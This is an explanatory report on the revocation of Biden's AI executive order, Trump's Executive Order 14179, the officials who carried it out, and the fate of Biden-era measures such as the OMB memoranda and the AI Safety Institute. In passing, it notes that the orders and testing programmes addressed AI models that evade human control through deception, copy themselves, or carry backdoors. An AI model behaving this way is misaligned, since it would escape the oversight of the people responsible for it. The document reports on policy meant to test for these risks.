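# The revocation of Biden's AI order and Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence"

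## What Biden's AI order required and how it was revoked

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", in which he set a new policy and told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the old one. Biden's order, Executive Order 14110, was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and in it Biden assigned tasks to most of the cabinet.

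The order was unusually important because Congress had passed no general law on AI. There was still no such law in August 2026, when *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jurisdictions and found that much of the American approach consisted of executive policy and existing agency powers. A new president can quickly change policy made this way.

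### What a president can do by executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress (Richards, 2021), traces the practice to George Washington, although neither the Constitution nor any statute defines it. To have legal force, an order must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated by statute. Courts can block an order that has neither basis. In January 2025, for example, a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order on birthright citizenship, as Bomboy (2025) recounts for the National Constitution Center. Congress can also override an order that uses delegated power, but the president can veto the attempt. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of orders.

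An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone changes it. The next president can change it most easily, since that takes only a new order and no one else's consent. Richards gives the example of a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Wilhelm, also of the Congressional Research Service, quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" one of Bush's orders.

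Revoking an executive order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done to carry it out. When Obama revoked two Bush orders on rulemaking in 2009, he added a separate instruction to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them. Soon after Biden's order was revoked in 2025, Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many of the rules Biden had called for would remain in place until the relevant agencies rescinded them.

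### The reporting requirement

Most of Biden's AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), assigned tasks to officials. Section 4.2 affected AI companies most directly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

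The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and usable across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching those abilities.

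Companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

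The order set thresholds for which models and computing clusters were covered, which would apply until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. A cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

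The model thresholds are in total operations and the cluster threshold is in operations per second, so dividing the first by the second gives a training time. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the general model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At half that speed, it would take a little over 23 days. At full speed, it would pass the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The general threshold therefore covered only very large training projects, while a biological model could qualify after a short run on the same machines.

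Caputo compares these figures with the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's general figure. He criticizes both for using the size of a training run to judge how dangerous a model is. By early 2025, developers were getting better results by other means, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Biden's order allowed for correction by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

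Section 4.2 required only information, and no developer needed approval before training or releasing a model. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, defended the reports in an interview carried in Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* (2023), saying "the companies can't grade their own homework here". According to the same article, White House officials conceded that wider enforcement powers would have to come from Congress.

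In section 4.2(c), Biden also told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud-computing providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents extra powers during a declared emergency, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. Because of this legal basis, the revocation later required a letter to Congress.

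### Standards, agencies, civil rights and workers

Biden's order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days to write generative AI companions to two of its guides, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a guide on secure software. NIST also had to draw up procedures for red-teaming and begin work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The government founded the AI Safety Institute inside NIST the day after the order came out, according to Caputo, and the institute mostly tested models in partnership with their developers.

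Section 10 set rules for the government's own use of AI. Biden gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The practices included checking data quality, testing for discrimination, telling people when AI was in use, monitoring systems after launch, and giving anyone harmed by a decision access to a human reviewer. Biden also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, and he assigned the new AI officers duties from Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. By July 2024, the government had finished guidance on agencies' high-risk uses of AI and issued a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes (Defense One, 2024).

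Section 7, on civil rights, directed the Attorney General to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including its use in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. It also directed the Department of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance on tenant-screening software, and the Secretary of Labor to issue guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. Section 6, on workers, called for studies of AI's effect on jobs and of how well federal programmes could support people it displaced, along with best practices for employers.

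Biden's order said that cabinet secretaries "shall" act, but it only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider doing so, because the president had less authority over them. Section 13(c) added the usual disclaimer that the order created no right anyone could enforce in court against the government, so a tenant turned down by a screening program could not use the order to sue an agency for failing to write the guidance.

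### The dispute before January 2025

Biden argued that the benefits of AI depended on controlling its risks. "It must be governed," he said in remarks carried by Michigan Public (2023). The order's opening section listed the results of irresponsible use as fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, stifled competition and threats to national security. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris described a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public. Two days later, in London, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. According to Fortune (2024), she and Biden rejected the idea that protecting the public meant giving up innovation, calling it a "false choice."

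Trump attacked the order within weeks on free speech grounds. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, he promised to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one", the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He tied the promise to a claim that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI against political speech. The order offers little support for that claim. Section 4.5, on AI-made content, directed the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting such material, and gave no agency power to remove it.

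The Republican Party (2024) added the promise to its platform that July. It pledged to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The two-sentence plank named no provision, but the complaint about leftwing ideas was most likely aimed at the order's sections on equity and organised labour.

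Trump's allies in the technology industry made more specific objections. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, objected to government scrutiny triggered by computing power and warned against "onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. JD Vance, then a senator and Trump's running mate, worried that early rules would "entrench the tech incumbents". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, faulted Biden in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* for acting alone and trying to write AI law "by executive decree".

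The argument that the order hindered innovation is strongest for section 4.2, which imposed reporting costs on companies and made them disclose sensitive plans. It is weaker for the rest of the order. Fortune described the order as mostly directed at the government's own use of AI and at standards that could help commercial adoption, and Biden also used it to ease visas for AI specialists and steer support to small firms. Thierer's point is harder to answer. The AI statutes Biden could cite were narrow, covering matters such as agencies' own use of the technology. Congress had passed no general law regulating AI, so much of his policy rested on an executive order that a later president could revoke.

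### The text of the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order and 77 other actions through *Executive Order 14148*, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (White House, 2025). Its second section begins, "The following executive actions are hereby revoked", and lists 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, lettered (a) to (zzz). Biden's AI order is item (ggg), the 59th, between an order ending COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank.

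The reasons Trump gave in the first section concern diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, open borders, and "climate extremism", which he blamed for inflation. The words "Artificial Intelligence" appear in the document only in the title of the order being revoked, so the official explanation signed that day does not include the campaign's arguments about innovation and censorship.

The list of revoked orders also included Biden's 2023 order on racial equity and his 2022 order on policing, which parts of the AI order's civil-rights section had built on. Trump left out two orders that Biden had signed in his last week in office, Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure and Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity, and both remained in force for the time being. He gave no reason for leaving them out. Their late date doesn't explain it, because the list includes an order of 16 January 2025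 on hiring former AmeriCorps volunteers.

In section 3, Trump told every agency head to take immediate steps to end what he called "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". In section 3(b), he told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, the White House offices that coordinate domestic and economic policy, to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked actions and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". They had 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to send him a list of further Biden actions to rescind and a list of replacements.

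That deadline applied to the two lists. The review itself had no deadline, and section 3 did not require the directors to publish their findings, so outsiders have little to check the review against. On 23 January, the White House assigned a different group of officials to review the measures taken under Biden's AI order, so the two reviews overlapped on AI. Work had already slowed by then. Eric Gastfriend, director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told reporters that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation, according to Fortune (2025).

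### The letter to Congress

On 17 March 2025 Trump reported the revocation in a letter to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, under the two statutes that govern national emergencies and the economic powers that come with them. He wrote that Biden's AI order had "amended" Executive Order 13694, in which Obama declared the cyber emergency of 2015, and that this emergency "remains in effect". The letter is printed with the rescissions order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

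"Amended" is a loose description. In section 4.2(c) Biden found that "additional steps" were needed to deal with the emergency and directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules for cloud providers, but he did not rewrite any of Obama's text. The letter's practical point is narrower than its wording might suggest. The revocation ended Biden's instruction to propose those rules but not the emergency that supplied their legal basis, so Trump or a later president could still use the same powers against foreign hackers or to regulate foreign customers of American cloud companies. The Defense Production Act also remained in force, since only Congress can repeal a statute, but Trump had withdrawn the presidential instruction to use it to collect reports from AI developers.

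## What Executive Order 14179 ordered and who was put in charge

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's AI order. The text, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), takes up less than two pages, compared with 36 for Biden's. Only two of its six sections, 4 and 5, give officials work to do.

### The purpose and the policy

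In section 1, Trump credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and an entrepreneurial spirit. He wrote that keeping this lead would require systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which restated the Republican platform's complaint about leftwing ideas in more official language. He did not define ideological bias or name a system that had it.

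Section 2 makes it U.S. policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 3 defines AI by the same federal statute as Biden's order, so the two orders cover the same technology.

Trump tied all his instructions to the policy of American AI dominance in section 2. Officials had to look for Biden-era measures that obstructed that policy, and nothing in sections 4 or 5 told them to look for bias. Dominance is a loose test, so much depended on who did the reviewing. A reviewer could call a requirement to check government software for discrimination an obstacle because it slows agencies down, or could keep it on the grounds that agencies will buy more AI if they trust it. Security testing takes developers time, but it arguably serves national security, which is one of the policy's stated aims.

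### The tasks and their deadlines

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The president's science and technology assistant, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser | Write an action plan and submit it to the president | 180 days (22 July 2025) |
| 5(a) | The same three officials | Review everything done under Biden's AI order and identify measures that conflict with the new policy | "Immediately", with no end date |
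| 5(a) | Heads of agencies | Suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so | None |
| 5(a) | The science and technology assistant and heads of agencies | Grant available exemptions until the changes are final | "Promptly" |
| 5(b) | The OMB director, with the science and technology assistant | Revise two OMB memoranda | 60 days (24 March 2025) |

Outsiders can check dates for only two of the tasks. The action plan was due to the president within 180 days, but Trump did not require anyone to publish it, so its publication date is only indirect evidence of whether the officials met the deadline.

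The OMB memoranda are easier to follow because they are public. M-24-10 governed how agencies use AI and contained the minimum practices Biden had called for, while M-24-18 governed how agencies buy it. Trump told OMB to revise them "as necessary" but did not tell it to withdraw them. A 2020 statute already required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, so some memorandum of this kind had to exist under any president.

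The review is the hardest part of the order to check because Trump did not ask for a list of the measures his advisers examined or objected to. Outsiders can see the results only where an agency later changed something.

### Why this order did not revoke Biden's

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the rescissions order on 20 January, three days before he issued Executive Order 14179. In section 5 of the later order, headed "Implementation of Order Revocation", he referred to Biden's order as "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Many summaries attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, probably because Trump wrote in section 1 that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", though no later section revokes any policy by name.

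The mistake appears in the OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. A national contact point added it in June 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it the next day. The entry gives the signing date as 20 January and lists the "immediate revocation" of Biden's order "and all actions taken under it" among the order's provisions.

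The claim about "all actions" is the most misleading part, because the OMB memoranda, the standards agency's guides and the rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes did not lapse with Biden's order. Section 5 covers only measures that agencies took under that order, whereas the OECD entry describes a general search for regulations that might inhibit AI innovation. An older regulation that hampered AI companies fell outside the review, although the action plan could recommend changing it.

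### The limits in the wording

Trump told agency heads to act on the review's findings "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The words "as appropriate" left them some discretion. The requirement to follow the law mattered most for binding regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency repealing one must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that can survive a court challenge. Agencies can usually withdraw guidance much faster.

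This explains why Trump also let agencies respond by "proposing" to suspend, revise or rescind a measure. An agency head could comply with the order by publishing a proposal, even if the old regulation stayed in force for months or longer.

In the meantime, Trump required officials to provide "all available exemptions authorized by" the measures. He created no new exemptions, so a regulation with no waiver clause would still bind everyone it covered. Some measures did allow waivers, including M-24-10, which let an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular system after assessing the risks in writing.

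Under section 6, the order does not change agencies' statutory powers, and carrying it out depends on available funds. Like Biden's order, it gives no one a right to sue, so a company could not use it to force an agency to drop a regulation.

The order places no duty on companies. The reporting requirement had lost its basis three days earlier, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and he did not replace it. The new order also does not mention safety testing. The word "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order, and "safety" does not appear at all. The government's AI Safety Institute therefore got no instruction from the new order to stop or continue testing models.

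### David Sacks

Trump chose David Sacks as his "A.I. & Crypto Czar" on 5 December 2024. Sacks, a longtime Silicon Valley entrepreneur and investor, had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He was still a partner there when he left the White House post, Bose reported for Reuters in March 2026.

Sacks's formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a position that did not require a Senate vote. Executive Order 14179 gave him a part in the action plan and the review, but not in revising the OMB memoranda or granting exemptions, and only agency heads could rescind anything. He therefore had less formal authority under the order than the science and technology assistant, who had a part in every task except the rescissions. In practice, his influence extended well beyond the order. According to Bose, he presided over a loosening of Biden-era restrictions on shipments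 of AI chips to China.

Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary appointee who may keep outside work. The law limits such employees to working 130 days in any 12 months, or about half the weekdays in a year. The days do not have to be consecutive, and The Daily Signal confirmed that Sacks did not serve his consecutively.

#### The ethics dispute

Federal criminal law bars officials, including special government employees, from taking part in matters that affect their own finances unless they obtain a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Both rested on a finding that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings and that the rest were too small, relative to his wealth, to affect the integrity of his work.

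Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that Sacks was guiding policy for an industry in which his firm invested. In September 2025 she and other Democrats asked whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit. That November, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies could help. Sacks said the article was a series of accusations he had already disproved. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

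The count does not show that Sacks shaped any decision to enrich himself, and "ties to AI" is a broad category when so many software companies use AI. But his compliance with the rules answers only part of the criticism. A waiver makes it legal for an official to work on matters in which he has a stake, but it does not remove the stake. The White House that judged Sacks's stake too small to matter had also appointed him.

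#### His views and his departure

Sacks wanted a single, light set of federal rules for AI rather than leaving regulation to the states. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would damage start-ups. He was more worried that governments would use AI for surveillance and censorship than that AI systems would escape human control. He was therefore likely to see many of Biden's measures as obstacles to American dominance.

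Sacks announced his departure on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios. Its other members, according to The Daily Signal, include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who had attacked Biden's order. The council only gives advice, but Sacks told Bloomberg that the new post would let him make recommendations on technology beyond AI. He kept some influence over AI policy after leaving. He had promised to keep working for the AI policy framework that Trump released the week before his announcement, and in May he reportedly objected to a draft executive order.

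### Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan

Michael Kratsios had already worked on AI policy in Trump's first term. He joined OSTP, the White House science office, in 2017, and the Senate confirmed him as the government's chief technology officer in 2019. He helped develop Trump's first executive order on AI, which promoted research and federal adoption. He also supported the OECD's AI principles, which call for systems to be robust, secure and safe. From July 2020 he was also the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Between Trump's terms he was an executive at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

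In December 2024 Trump picked him for two positions, director of OSTP and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Only the directorship requires Senate confirmation. Executive Order 14179 assigned its tasks to the Assistant to the President, so the work did not have to wait for the Senate. The Senate confirmed him as director by 74 votes to 25 on 25 March 2025, the day after the OMB deadline. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 21 of the votes for him came from outside the party.

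Kratsios shares Sacks's preference for light regulation, and in September 2025 he told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. He was still directing OSTP in December 2026. The third official named in the order was the national security adviser. Marco Rubio took over that role from Mike Waltz in May 2025, during work on the action plan.

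The order did not name a role for Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but he played a central part in the action plan as senior policy adviser on AI, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). In May 2026 he also helped broker an agreement that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, although the order had not mentioned testing. Constantin reported that Krishnan would leave at the end of June to start an outside institution focused on AI policy.

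### Who led White House AI policy in December 2026

No single official took over from Sacks at first. In June 2026 Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a broader group whose influence was growing:

- Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had just imposed export controls on Anthropic.
- Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, handled safety concerns that Amazon raised about the company.
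- Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on Sacks's and Krishnan's agenda, including the effort to override state AI laws.
- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had helped to reopen communication with Anthropic.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was also holding technical meetings, but he thought Bessent's department had become too involved. Kratsios does not appear in the Axios account.

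Reports differ on how far Wiles was in charge of AI policy. Axios wrote that she had not typically been involved in it day to day. After she left the post, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months and said she had coordinated the various departments. Both descriptions could be accurate if she settled disputes between departments and left the details to others. Her formal role also grew that June. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that a new order gave her a specific part in designating "covered frontier models", a category of the most capable systems.

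On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members.

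Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, called Clayton the AI czar, a label Sacks had carried. But Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, and he leads a group, whereas Sacks had been an individual adviser. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. It therefore depends on Trump's backing and on the powers its members hold in their own agencies.

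Kratsios gained a more direct role in testing AI models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is the former AI Safety Institute, and the administration has since renamed it again to include "Super Intelligence". In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage it six months earlier. The following month, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press account of concerns about the centre's independence, after officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office.

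The task force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A month later, on 6 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller (LAist, *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*, 2026). She was to move to a different role, according to Phillips (*Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*, 2026). If the task force reports to whoever is chief of staff, it now reports to Miller, but it is less clear that he has taken over Wiles's work of coordinating the departments.

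By December 2026, Clayton had the strongest claim to lead White House AI policy. He chaired the task force that met six large AI and technology companies on 3 December to set dates for their voluntary safety commitments. Kratsios attended as head of OSTP (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Clayton's mandate may be short, because the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. For advice on the risks, the task force has turned to the science council that Sacks left the White House to co-chair.

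## Which Biden-era measures were rescinded, revised or kept

The revocation of Biden's AI order did not deal with what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings observed. Anyone who wants to know what survived has to take each measure separately and ask four questions:

- Did it rest on Biden's AI order alone, or also on a statute or another order?
- Was it guidance, a proposed rule, a final rule or an institution?
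- Who had the power to undo it?
- Which document shows that they did?

A measure that rested only on Biden's order lost its legal basis on 20 January 2025, but one that also rested on a statute could outlast the order. A proposed rule binds no one, so an agency can let it lapse, whereas a final rule remains law until the agency issues another rule to change or repeal it. Officials often announce a change long before they make it, so an announcement alone does not show that a measure has changed.

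| Measure | Basis | Type | Who could undo it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement | Biden's AI order and the Defense Production Act | Presidential instruction, plus a proposed rule of 11 September 2024 | The president and the Commerce Department | Trump withdrew the instruction on 20 January 2025 (rescissions order) |
| M-24-10, on using AI | Biden's AI order and two statutes | Guidance that binds agencies | OMB | Replaced on 3 April 2025 (M-25-21) |
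| M-24-18, on buying AI | Same | Same | OMB | Replaced on 3 April 2025 (M-25-22) |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Institution | Commerce Department | Renamed, with a new mission, on 3 June 2025 (department statement) |
| Ban on discrimination by AI in health programmes | Affordable Care Act | Final rule | Health department, by a new rule | Not affected by the revocation |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | President's own powers | Presidential memorandum | The president | Left off the January 2025 list; later status unclear |
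| AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Statute | Voluntary guidance | NIST | Kept |
| AI infrastructure order, January 2025 | President's own powers and statutes | Executive order | The president | Revoked on 23 July 2025 (Executive Order 14318) |
| Export rule on AI chips, January 2025 | Export control statute | Interim final rule | Commerce Department, by a new rule | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly rescinded on 19 November 2026 (new rule) |

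The risk framework, the infrastructure order and the chip rule did not come from Biden's AI order, so they fell outside the review that Trump ordered in Executive Order 14179. But people often count them as part of the same rollback. The infrastructure order and the chip rule were rolled back in different ways.

### The OMB memoranda

OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after the 60-day deadline set by Executive Order 14179. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. Each expressly rescinds its predecessor.

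OMB had to replace the old guidance rather than just withdraw it, because Congress had required such guidance in 2020 and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The 2022 act directed OMB to draw on the principles in Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI, which neither he nor Biden rescinded.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency | Every agency |
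| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly, with details of risks | Yearly, with contents for OMB to specify |
| Uses that need risk checks | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals | Required | Required |
| Separate monitoring for discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Telling people harmed by a decision, and letting people opt out | Required | Dropped |
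| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides | Chief AI officer decides |
| Deadline for the risk checks | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

OMB kept the requirement that agencies appoint a chief AI officer but changed its basis. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) based the requirement on Biden's order, while OMB's new memorandum bases it on Trump's orders of 2020 and 2025. An agency could keep the same person in the job.

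*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares M-24-10, the Biden-era memorandum on AI use, with its replacement and finds more continuity than change. OMB cut the document from about 14,700 words to 9,700, but kept the definition of AI and the requirement that agencies stop using any high-impact system that fails the minimum practices. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in Biden's science office, so she has some reason to see its influence in the replacement. But the texts support this finding, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also described the new memoranda as "largely pursuing the same goals".

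M-25-21's rules for waivers are fairly strict as written. A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them.

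The cuts mainly reduced the rights of individuals. Agencies must still offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but they no longer have to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision has harmed. People who don't know that software helped to reject their claim are less likely to contest its role. OMB also removed the explicit discussion of equity, but impact assessments must still cover unlawful discrimination, and monitoring must look for possible violations of civil rights law. OMB took election systems and many uses in education off the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, although the general definition could still cover them.

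The later deadline may have mattered as much as the cuts. M-24-10 required agencies to have their risk checks in place by December 2024 or stop using the systems. The new memorandum kept the stop-use rule, which Friedler and Selbst treat as one of the main provisions to survive, but it gave agencies another year to document their compliance. Friedler and Selbst also compare only the texts, and agencies can follow similar instructions with very different degrees of care.

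M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. It tells agencies to favour American AI and avoid dependence on a single vendor. Contracts must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a White House release (2025) that "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" had held agencies back. The memorandum still requires agencies to consider risks to privacy and civil rights throughout a purchase.

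### The reporting requirement

The Commerce Department never finalized the reporting requirement as a regulation under Biden. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months. It kept the general threshold for models in Biden's order but raised the minimum network speed for covered computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

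The law firm Steptoe explained that the draft rested mainly on Biden's AI order and the Defense Production Act. When Trump revoked the order, BIS had no final rule to repeal. BIS does not appear to have finalised the draft since, and it is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew it. Withdrawal would have little practical effect, because a proposed rule imposes no duties.

It is also unclear what happened to the information already collected. BIS ran a pilot survey of AI developers in 2024, before it proposed the rule, and the revocation did not require the department to delete, return or stop using the answers. The Defense Production Act limits publication of confidential business information gathered under it, so outsiders may never find out.

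A later administration could revive the requirement using BIS's draft. BIS designed the draft as an addition to its regulations on industrial surveys, which did not depend on Biden's AI order. BIS would still need to update the thresholds and, most likely, take public comments again.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute but changed its name and purpose. On 3 June 2025 he announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). This overstated the institute's power, since it could not stop the release of an AI model.

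Much of the testing work carried over. Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to run unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden's order had listed similar dangers, along with models that evade human control through deception. The Commerce Department's list for American models omits that last danger, though the words "such as" left CAISI free to study it. The nearest item is a search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the systems of foreign adversaries.

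He also gave the centre tasks that have little to do with safety. CAISI was to track international competition in AI and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore had to assess American companies' products impartially while defending those companies' interests abroad. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

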